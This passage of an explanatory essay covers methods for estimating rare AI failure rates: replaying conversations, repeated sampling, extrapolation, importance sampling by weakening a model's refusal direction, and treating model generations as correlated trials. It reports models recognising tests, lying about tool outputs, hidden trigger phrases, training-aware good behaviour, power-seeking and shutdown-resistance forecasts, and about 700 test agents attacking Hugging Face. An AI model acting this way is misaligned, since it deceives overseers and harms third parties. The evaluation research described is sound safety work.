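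The rates also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

Complaints would be a poor way to find these failures. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. At OpenAI, Sheahan looked for failures in conversations where the user's mood got worse, and found that the model was about twice as likely to break the company's rules in them. This method works for failures that upset the user, such as a ruined spreadsheet, but it would probably miss failures that please the user, such as the model telling him he is a prophet.

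### Whether models can tell a replay from a test

A failure rate from a test is misleading if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests for undesirable behaviour. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote them.

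Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from six groups of conventional tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

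The researchers also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. This reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 27% of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. The last two rates are both tiny, but the real rate is 2.6 times the replayed one, so replay does not perfectly reproduce real use. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

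Replaying the work of agents is harder, because an agent acts on files and websites that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to forecast. They therefore had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 12% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the original files, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The result applies to one company's programming work and to a judge model from early 2026, and a more capable model may detect differences that this one missed.

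### What outsiders can measure

Researchers outside the companies can't access private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had five OpenAI models write new final answers. A failure must have a rate of at least about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

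The forecasts were rough but useful. In the main study, forecasts from replaying WildChat differed from the real rates of three models by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also identified the model with the lower failure rate 64% of the time. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers from one that happens once in 100,000, but usually not enough to show that a new model is twice as safe as the last.

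The errors were much larger for failures that involve tools or longer tasks, such as lying about a tool's output. WildChat contains few such conversations, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which sometimes shows that the model knew a claim was false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error for dishonesty and similar failures only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

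Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. They suggest the rankings agree because Petri's overall scores also depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly. The agreement may instead mean that ordinary failures predict dangerous ones. The grader was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models, though a second OpenAI grader gave nearly the same ranking.

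Anyone can repeat this comparison, since the prompts are public and anyone can pay to use the models, but only the companies can check whether the resulting failure rates match those in real use. OpenAI has done so for its own models using WildChat, which was collected from ChatGPT users. It is unclear whether WildChat would predict the failures of Claude or Gemini as well.

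## Estimating failures rarer than the test sample can show

By replaying conversations, OpenAI can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. To estimate rarer ones, researchers can send a language model the same query 10,000 times, always from the same starting point. The model chooses each token partly at random, so they get many different answers. An airline can't repeat one flight 10,000 times with the same crew, weather and worn parts to see how often it crashes.

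The share of bad answers across repeated samples of a query estimates its elicitation probability. Repeated sampling can therefore distinguish a query that fails once in 1,000 tries from one that fails once in a billion. An ordinary test runs each query only once, so both would probably look safe.

Researchers can calculate in a single run how likely a model is to write a particular sentence, without sampling any answers. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of one in ten, the model will write it on average once in 10 billion answers.

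### The same query 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues sent 313 requests for harmful help to five small open models, whose weights anyone can download. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. The first column of results is for a single answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
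|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per query can change which model looks safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers it responded harmfully to more.

With 10,000 answers per query, the grader also has 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that the grader was more accurate than this, because even if every flag there were wrong, the false alarm rate would be only about one in 50,000. But the rate may be higher for models that write different kinds of answers.

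Olmo never gave a harmful answer to 82% of the queries, but by the rule of three, the probability of eliciting one could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 for each of those queries.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries. Suppose a company has tested 1,000 queries and wants to know the highest elicitation probability among the next 100,000. It first converts each measured probability $p$ into a score:

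$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$. The company then ranks the queries and works out, for each of the ten highest scores, the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high. It fits a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

$$\ln S=a\psi+b$$

The highest score among $n$ queries should be roughly the level that one query in $n$ reaches. Setting $S=1/n$ and solving for the score gives

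$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

The last step converts the score back into a probability, $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which $\ln S$ falls in a straight line at the highest scores. They support this assumption with an analogy to how models improve with more training, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it.

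In a small example, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest has one in 10,000. Their scores are $-2.63$ and $-2.22$, and their shares are 1/100 and 1/1,000. If the other eight points lie on the same line, then $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
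| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The forecasts depend heavily on a few queries. If the line put the riskiest test query at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 18%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error, because they would falsely reassure a company relying on them.

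The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor in the thousands on average.

Most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence giving away the forbidden information, because a single run is enough to calculate it. Many other sentences would do the same harm, so this measure understates the risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether they contained a key term. The method correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which no test query produced the term more than half the time but a later query did.

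Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in 2025 is a 2.5-million-fold increase. They expect this larger increase to require only slightly more extrapolation, but on their logarithmic scale it is more than twice the distance they tested. In the example above, the line would put the highest elicitation probability at about one half. Such a line always approaches certainty if extended far enough, so it can't describe a model whose elicitation probability stays below one in 1,000 for every possible query. A model might stay below that limit if a separate filter blocks nearly all bad answers.

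### Making a rare answer common

The method of Jones and colleagues needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring small ones by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They create a less safe version of the model, sample its answers, and correct for how much more often it writes them. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the less safe version's probability, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from $k$ answers is

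$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the less safe version gives the same answer once in 100. Among 1,000 answers from the less safe version, about ten are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is $10\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\div 1{,}000$, or one in a million. Sampling the original model directly would take about a million answers to produce one harmful answer.

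To make the less safe version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and weakening activity in that direction makes the model refuse less often. Weakening it too much produces answers that the original model would almost never write. The weights given to the answers in the estimate then vary so widely that a few answers dominate it. The researchers therefore mix in the original model's probabilities or let the altered model write only the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings.

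This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that probability, 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer, and the upper bound would then be 60 times the true value.

The method has been checked less well at low probabilities. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per query, and a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average in that many samples. They also left out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. For one Phi-4 query, the method estimates the probability of a harmful answer at about five in a trillion, which direct sampling can't confirm.

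All five models were small and open, and the experiments tested single answers given without prior reasoning. Importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so for most frontier models, only the companies that developed them could use this version of it.

### Failures that the altered model does not share

Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong estimate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original makes one kind of mistake once in 10,000 answers and a second kind once in a million, but the altered model makes only the second kind. The estimate will then be close to one in a million, about 100 times too low, and the sample will not reveal the error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage.

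*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports clear cases of importance sampling underestimating failure rates when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was tested on writing secure code. In one task, direct sampling found a security flaw in 12 of every 100,000 answers. Importance sampling gave a rate about 80 times lower, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 2% of the directly measured rate. The altered model's failures included none of the flawed programs found by direct sampling, and the interval reflected only the variation among the failures that the altered model did produce.

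Their own method, ALE, uses two versions of a model, one with more safety training than the other. It calculates how the extra training changed the probability of each token, then reverses and exaggerates that change until failures are common. A setting $\alpha$ controls how far it goes: $-1$ is the safer version, 0 is the less safe one, and higher values are less safe still. From the failures at one high setting $\alpha^*$, the researchers measure the failure rate $P$ and calculate the slope $s$ of its logarithm. They then extrapolate back to a lower setting $\beta$:

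$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}$$

In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at a setting of 4.5. With an invented slope of 1.8, the estimate for the safer version would be about 6 failures per million. A slope 10% steeper would reduce it to 2.3 per million, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot when extrapolating this far.

Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, which was as low as a few per 100,000. Each batch needed only about 1,000 graded answers, plus a larger number of ungraded ones. In the task where importance sampling's estimate was 80 times too low, ALE's was only 31% too high. ALE did worse in other tasks, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. Software could check whether the code was secure, so grading errors probably mattered less than they would for chatbot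 answers.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original, unaltered model. They start many answers and pause at intervals to see which seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous. The method makes about 50 copies of each and keeps about 500 of the other 990. Each copy carries a weight of 1/50,000, so the dangerous group still counts for 1% of the total. The copies continue separately, which gives the rare failure many more chances to appear.

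The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many repetitions, even if the researchers misjudge which answers look dangerous. Direct sampling is also unbiased. But an unbiased method can return zero nearly every time and a figure far too high the rest of the time, so a single estimate of zero gives little reassurance.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) takes methods that physicists use to simulate rare events and adapts them to language models. Angell and colleagues note that the paper's experiments measured the readability of simple stories rather than safety failures.

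### Searching for rare inputs

An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), looked for rare queries instead of rare answers. Wu and Hilton made their models always choose the most likely token, so each input had one fixed output, and estimated how often a random input would produce a particular token. The failure rate that users see depends on both which queries they send and the randomness in the model's answers, because it is the average elicitation probability over all those queries.

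The models were tiny, with one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run each one on 4.3 billion random inputs to approximate the true token probabilities. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. A one-in-a-billion token appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens were rough.

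"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model will produce a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any such inputs. Its best version records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

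This resembles how aircraft engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion probability by multiplying larger ones, and it is also correct only if the parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, but both approaches did better than direct sampling.

Searching for inputs that produce a target output becomes less reliable as the target gets rarer. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that produces the rarest targets, so its estimate falls to zero. The paper's method divides the path to a rare output into more likely stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six stages with a probability of one in ten each would give one in a million.

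### A trigger that no test query contains

Suppose one message in a million contains a phrase that makes a model fail half the time. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, this would cause about 1,250 failures a day. A random test set of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of not including the phrase. If researchers send each of these queries 10,000 times, they get 10 million answers but still have only 1,000 different queries, so they will probably not see the failure.

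The more sophisticated methods have the same problem. Extrapolation fits a line to the riskiest test queries, which are unrelated to the trigger. Importance sampling can give the correct elicitation probability for every test query and still miss the trigger. Altering the model may make other failures more common, but there is no reason to expect it to reveal what happens when someone uses the trigger phrase.

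Wu and Hilton discuss the especially difficult case of a model that behaves well only when it finds signs that it is in training. They suggest building a set of artificial inputs so broad that every input the model could meet in real use has some chance of appearing, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not produce one by accident.

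The chance of hitting a trigger in such a broad set could be extremely small. If each token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular ten-token phrase would appear at a given position in about one in $10^{47}$ inputs. Wu and Hilton's experiments covered probabilities no lower than one in a billion.

They hope that methods like activation extrapolation will eventually work where searching cannot. Their example is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit number, but treating the output as random gives its probability as one in $2^{256}$. A calculation that assumes independence could easily miss a deliberately planted trigger, because the output after the trigger is not random.

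### A change in what people ask

When familiar kinds of queries become more or less common, a company can update the overall failure rate from each kind's elicitation probability and new share of messages, without sampling the model again.

But queries that seem familiar can have very different elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For 100 of the requests, they compared the original wording with the riskiest rewording by sampling 100 answers to each.

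| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Choosing the riskiest of 25 versions gives a higher rate, but a user who keeps rewording a refused request does much the same thing. Rewording the Phi-4 query raised its estimated probability from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. For the same request, importance sampling estimated Qwen2.5-7B's probability at zero with the original wording and 14% with a different one.

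The researchers also used 30% of the reworded queries to reliably forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. They divided the queries at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both parts. The result is good evidence that the method works for more queries of a known kind, but it doesn't show whether the method works for a new use. Jones and colleagues also tested only queries from the same source as those they had measured.

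### A long agent run

An agent run also has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given task ends in a particular failure when the agent starts again from the same state. Measuring it takes much more time and work. Repeating a one-hour task 10,000 times, one run after another, takes more than a year, and researchers have to restore the files, websites and tools each time.

Importance sampling gets harder with each turn of a conversation. Angell and colleagues propose a version for conversations with several turns, in which a second model plays the user, but they did not test it. A conversation's weight is the product of the weights of all the model's answers in it, so small differences between the original and altered models compound.

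A simple calculation shows how quickly. Suppose the natural logarithm of the weight varies with a standard deviation $\sigma$ at each step, independently of the other steps and roughly in a bell curve. After $T$ steps, $k$ failed runs of the altered model carry about as much information as

$$k\,e^{-\sigma^2T}$$

runs with equal weights. With $\sigma=0.5$, 1,000 failed runs of ten steps are worth about 80. At 40 steps they are worth less than one, because a single run usually carries most of the weight. Keeping the altered model closer to the original reduces $\sigma$, but it also makes failures rarer.

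Asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources than letting it act. Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet's job and personality, and forecast how often it would choose options such as gaining power or resisting a shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by only 5 percentage points on average. But the researchers warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match the model's behaviour in more open-ended situations.

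The copying method of Liu and colleagues could suit agents better because it doesn't multiply the weights of an altered model. Researchers would pause a run that seems to be going wrong and continue it many times from that point. They would need to copy the agent's whole working environment along with its text. Copying is feasible for a folder of files on an isolated computer, but not for an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

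## Why many queries to one model are not many independent trials

Repeated sampling can measure one model's failure rate very precisely, but users will soon be talking to a different model. How well the old measurements predict the new model's failure rate depends on what causes the failures.

In February 2025, a TUI Airways Boeing 737 MAX hit swans while climbing out of London and suffered substantial damage. The collision didn't increase the danger to any other 737 MAX, whereas the faulty MCAS software endangered all of them because every 737 MAX carried it. Engineers call failures that share one origin "common-cause failures".

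A language model sometimes fails by chance, giving one user a bad answer that it would almost never repeat. It can also fail because of a flaw from training, which is present in every copy of the model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless flaw of this kind. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward it used in training to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to favour answers with these creatures over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins, so the mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality.

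A shared flaw can cause failures that are scattered across users and dates and look independent. For example, MCAS pushed the nose down only when a sensor failed, and the goblins appeared only in some answers.

### What a billion queries are worth

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they take several measurements from one animal. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* (Sikkel, Francis and colleagues, 2017) reports on heart cells from rats with and without heart failure. When the analysis treated about 150 cells as independent, one part of the heartbeat signal seemed significantly slower in the sick rats. The difference was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for the cells coming from only 20 rats.

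The same correction works for $k$ models that each answer $m$ queries. Count each failure as 1 and each acceptable answer as 0, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result. Two results from the same model have a correlation $r$, and results from different models have none. The sum of one model's results then has the variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2$$

The first term comes from the $m$ separate results, and the second from the $m(m-1)$ ways to pair one result with another. Adding up $k$ models and dividing by $(km)^2$ gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

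$$\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr)$$

With $n$ independent trials, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The effective sample size is the $n$ that makes the two equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches $k/r$. In an example from Sikkel and colleagues, 200 cells, 20 from each of ten rats, give about as much information as 19 independent cells when the correlation between cells from the same rat is 0.5.

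The table applies the formula to 20 models with a billion queries each.

| Correlation within a model | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 billion |
| 0.000001 | 20 million |
| 0.01 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample size would be 2,000 whether each model received one billion queries or ten billion. Only adding models would increase it. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that, in groups of 1,000 people, the same correlation makes standard errors 3.3 times as large as they would be if the observations were independent. With a billion queries per model, the factor is about 3,200.

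A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it can describe a serious flaw. Suppose that a few models have a flaw that makes them fail in a share $f$ of queries, while the others never fail. If $p$ is the average failure rate across all models, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{f-p}{1-p}$$

When few models have the flaw, the correlation is close to $f$, the rate at which a flawed model fails. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that a flawed model fails about once in 100 queries. A billion queries would certainly reveal that, so if none of the 20 models has failed, none of them has the flaw. It is still uncertain how many future models will have it, and there have been only 20 trials from which to estimate that.

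More generally, $r$ is the variance of the failure rate across models, divided by $p(1-p)$. In Williams and colleagues' measurements, GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of 100,000 answers and GPT-5.4 in 207, which implies that $r$ is roughly 0.0007. Each model's record, however large, is then worth about 1,350 independent answers for predicting another model's rate. This estimate uses only two models and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the effective sample is clearly far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of conversations in the study.

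This correction applies only when a sample is used to support a claim about a model that wasn't tested. If someone uses a random sample of GPT-5.4's answers to estimate GPT-5.4's own failure rate in the same kind of use, nearly every answer adds information.

### When more tests stop adding confidence

Software engineers have studied what happens when testers wrongly assume that their tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each test fails with probability $x$, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability $c$. The probability of $n$ tests without a failure is then

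$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-c)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the tests are independent, $c$ equals $x$ and the formula becomes $(1-x)^n$. If $c$ is 1, all tests succeed or all fail, and the probability is $1-x$ for any number of tests.

One of their examples uses a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where a safety system should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, 99% confidence that the system meets this target takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. If 99% of failures are followed by another one, failures come in runs of about 100, and the same confidence takes about 4.6 million tests. If all tests succeed or fail together, no number of tests is enough.

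Testers rarely know which of these cases they are in. Salako and Zhao therefore allow for some doubt, such as a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, and calculate the lowest confidence compatible with that doubt. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence at first rises almost as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an engineer gives a system a 60% chance of being good, meaning it fails once in 100,000 tests, and a 40% chance of being bad, meaning it fails once in 1,000. The middle column shows her confidence if she assumes the tests are independent. In the last column, she assigns 5 of the 40 percentage points to the possibility that the system is bad and its tests all succeed or all fail together.

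| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the system is good, assuming independence | Confidence with the 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 77% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.05% |

Even the good system should have failed about ten times in a million tests. A perfect record is therefore better explained by a flaw in the tests. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and a checking program that misses failures. Tests of language models can have the same flaws if the questions differ from those in real use or the grader is poor.

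The fall to 0.05% depends on assuming that the system can't be perfect. If the engineer gave 10 of her 60 percentage points to a system that never fails, her confidence after a million tests would be 67%. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this. Their method also calculates the worst case, so it gives a lower limit on confidence rather than a best estimate. Even so, a small doubt that hardly matters after 1,000 tests can outweigh everything else after a million.

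*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a follow-up paper, found that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a record with none. In its example, one isolated failure in 100,000 tests would raise an engineer's confidence from 82% to almost 100%, because it would rule out the possibility that all tests succeed or fail together. It would also show that her tests can detect a failure.

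Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable for a system that responds to rare demands and returns to its original state after each one. Separate chats come fairly close to this, since most start afresh. A long agent run doesn't, because an early mistake stays in the agent's files and notes and can lead to others. But even separate chats with the same model share whatever flaws its training produced.

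### The generation as the trial

For a flaw that affects a whole model, each generation is one trial. Suppose that a share $q$ of generations have a certain flaw, and that none of the $k$ generations so far has shown it. The calculation behind the rule of three then gives the 95% upper bound on $q$, and with so few trials the exact version is better than the approximation:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/k}$$

There is no official count of generations. A narrow count, which leaves out smaller versions and models intended mainly for programmers, includes ten of OpenAI's main models: GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One could argue that the six models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol are revisions of a single model, which would reduce the count to five.

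Another way is to count the models that have been the most capable of their time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on this index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. With GPT-4, that makes about 18 models. The median model led for about seven weeks, so at that rate the count would reach 26 after roughly another year.

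| What counts as a generation | Number | Upper bound for the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main models, with GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol as one | 5 | 45% |
| OpenAI's main models, each counted separately | 10 | 26% |
| Models that have led Epoch AI's index | 18 | 15% |
| The same list after eight more leaders | 26 | 11% |

These bounds are high because the clean record is short, and they don't estimate how likely the next generation is to have a serious flaw. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 generations without a serious flaw, or about 40 years with a new leading model every seven weeks. The bounds also assume that somebody would have noticed a flaw, which is doubtful for harms that take longer to appear than the year or two for which most models are available.

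### Generations that can do more

The calculation assumes that model generations are exchangeable, so the next one is no more likely to have the flaw than any earlier one. This assumption is hard to defend while models are quickly becoming more capable. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month, and its o3 scored 147 seven months later.

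Some failures require a certain ability. A model that can't break into a well-protected computer system will never do so, and its clean record is no evidence about a successor that can. Only the generations capable of a failure should count as trials for it. If only three of the ten OpenAI models were capable of it, the upper bound is 63% instead of 26%, and if only the latest one was, the bound is 95%.

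Capability can also change how a familiar flaw appears. A model that exaggerates its success may write a misleading sentence in a chat, but as an agent with access to a company's accounts it may hide a loss. A rising capability score therefore weakens the case for treating older and newer models as repeated draws from the same population. It doesn't show that newer models fail more often, because they may also have better safety training.

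One can reply that one model's behaviour should be informative about the next, because the same company often trains both with similar methods and data. For example, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins much more often than earlier models did, and GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned them even more often. Anyone who knew GPT-5.4's habits could have predicted this. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5.

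This is a good reply for a model that really is a close relative. But the resemblance also means that ten related generations tell us less about models in general. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the formula for the effective sample size gives

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.5}\approx1.8$$

The record of ten related models may be good evidence about an eleventh that the company trains in the same way, but poor evidence about one trained in a new way, as the first reasoning models were. The number of queries that older models answered therefore does not by itself determine how much their record should count as evidence about a new one.

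### Why dozens of aircraft types tell us more

Boeing's accident statistics list 32 types of jet individually, not many more than the number of leading AI models. At least one type, the 737 MAX, had a design fault that affected the whole type and caused crashes. With one such fault among 32 types, the upper bound on the chance that the next type has one is 14%, which is higher than the bound for 26 AI generations without a failure. Aviation would therefore have no advantage over AI if only the number of designs mattered.

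The advantage comes partly from long service. Most of next year's flights will be on types that airlines already operate, so passengers seldom depend on a prediction about a new one. Boeing's list of accidents in 2025 includes a 46-year-old Boeing 727 that was still carrying cargo in Colombia. When a type flies for decades, its record shows its flaws, including those that appear only with age.

Long service also gives engineers time to correct a design and see whether the correction works. The 737 MAX has flown with new software since its grounding ended, and every flight adds evidence about the corrected aircraft. AI companies can change a model much faster than Boeing can change an aircraft, but they often do it by training a new one, which may have new flaws. Their corrections can also come too late. After finding the cause of the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training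 data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex telling the model to avoid goblins.

Finally, many aircraft accidents have little to do with the type of aircraft. Of the 36 accidents that Boeing counts in 2025, ten were tail strikes on landing, involving seven aircraft models. Four were collisions on the ground with a vehicle or another aircraft. In four more, the aircraft hit swans or an unidentified object, flew through hail or was struck by lightning. Such events rarely make the next flight of the same type more dangerous, so the outcomes of different flights are only weakly correlated, and a million flights count as almost a million independent trials.

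Even failures on different flights can share a cause in the type of aircraft. Four of the ten tail strikes involved the Airbus A321neo, perhaps because of its long fuselage or because airlines fly so many of them. After an engine came off a UPS freighter in Louisville, the obvious question was whether the same thing could happen to other aircraft of that type. But these cases are exceptions in aviation, and investigators can look for them one by one. Every answer from a language model comes from the same weights, so a shared cause could explain almost any failure.

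### One failure or 700

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, published the main counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. About 1,200 of them were in contact with one another, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

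Of the 1,200 agents, 58% took part. If they had acted independently, the 95% interval for that share would be 56% to 61%. But they were in contact, and many ran on the same model. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them would reduce the effective sample size to about ten and widen the interval to roughly 28% to 89%. Tens of thousands of agents were launched, which means at least 20,000, so the share of all launched agents that took part is a few per cent at most. Neither share is a good estimate of how often a single agent would do this on its own.

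The incident counts as one failure in an estimate of how often such attacks begin. Aviation analysts likewise count the collision near Washington as one fatal accident, although 67 people died. With only one event, the expected number of such attacks in a similar period of testing could be anything from 0.025 to 5.57. Treating the 700 agents as separate failures would shrink the relative error to about 4% without adding any information about how attacks start.

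The number 700 still matters because it measures how far the failure spread. An attack by 700 agents can do more harm than an attack by one, so a safety measure that stops agents from joining would be valuable even if it never stopped the first agent from starting an attack. But 700 is the size of a single attack, and the next one could involve three agents or 10,000.

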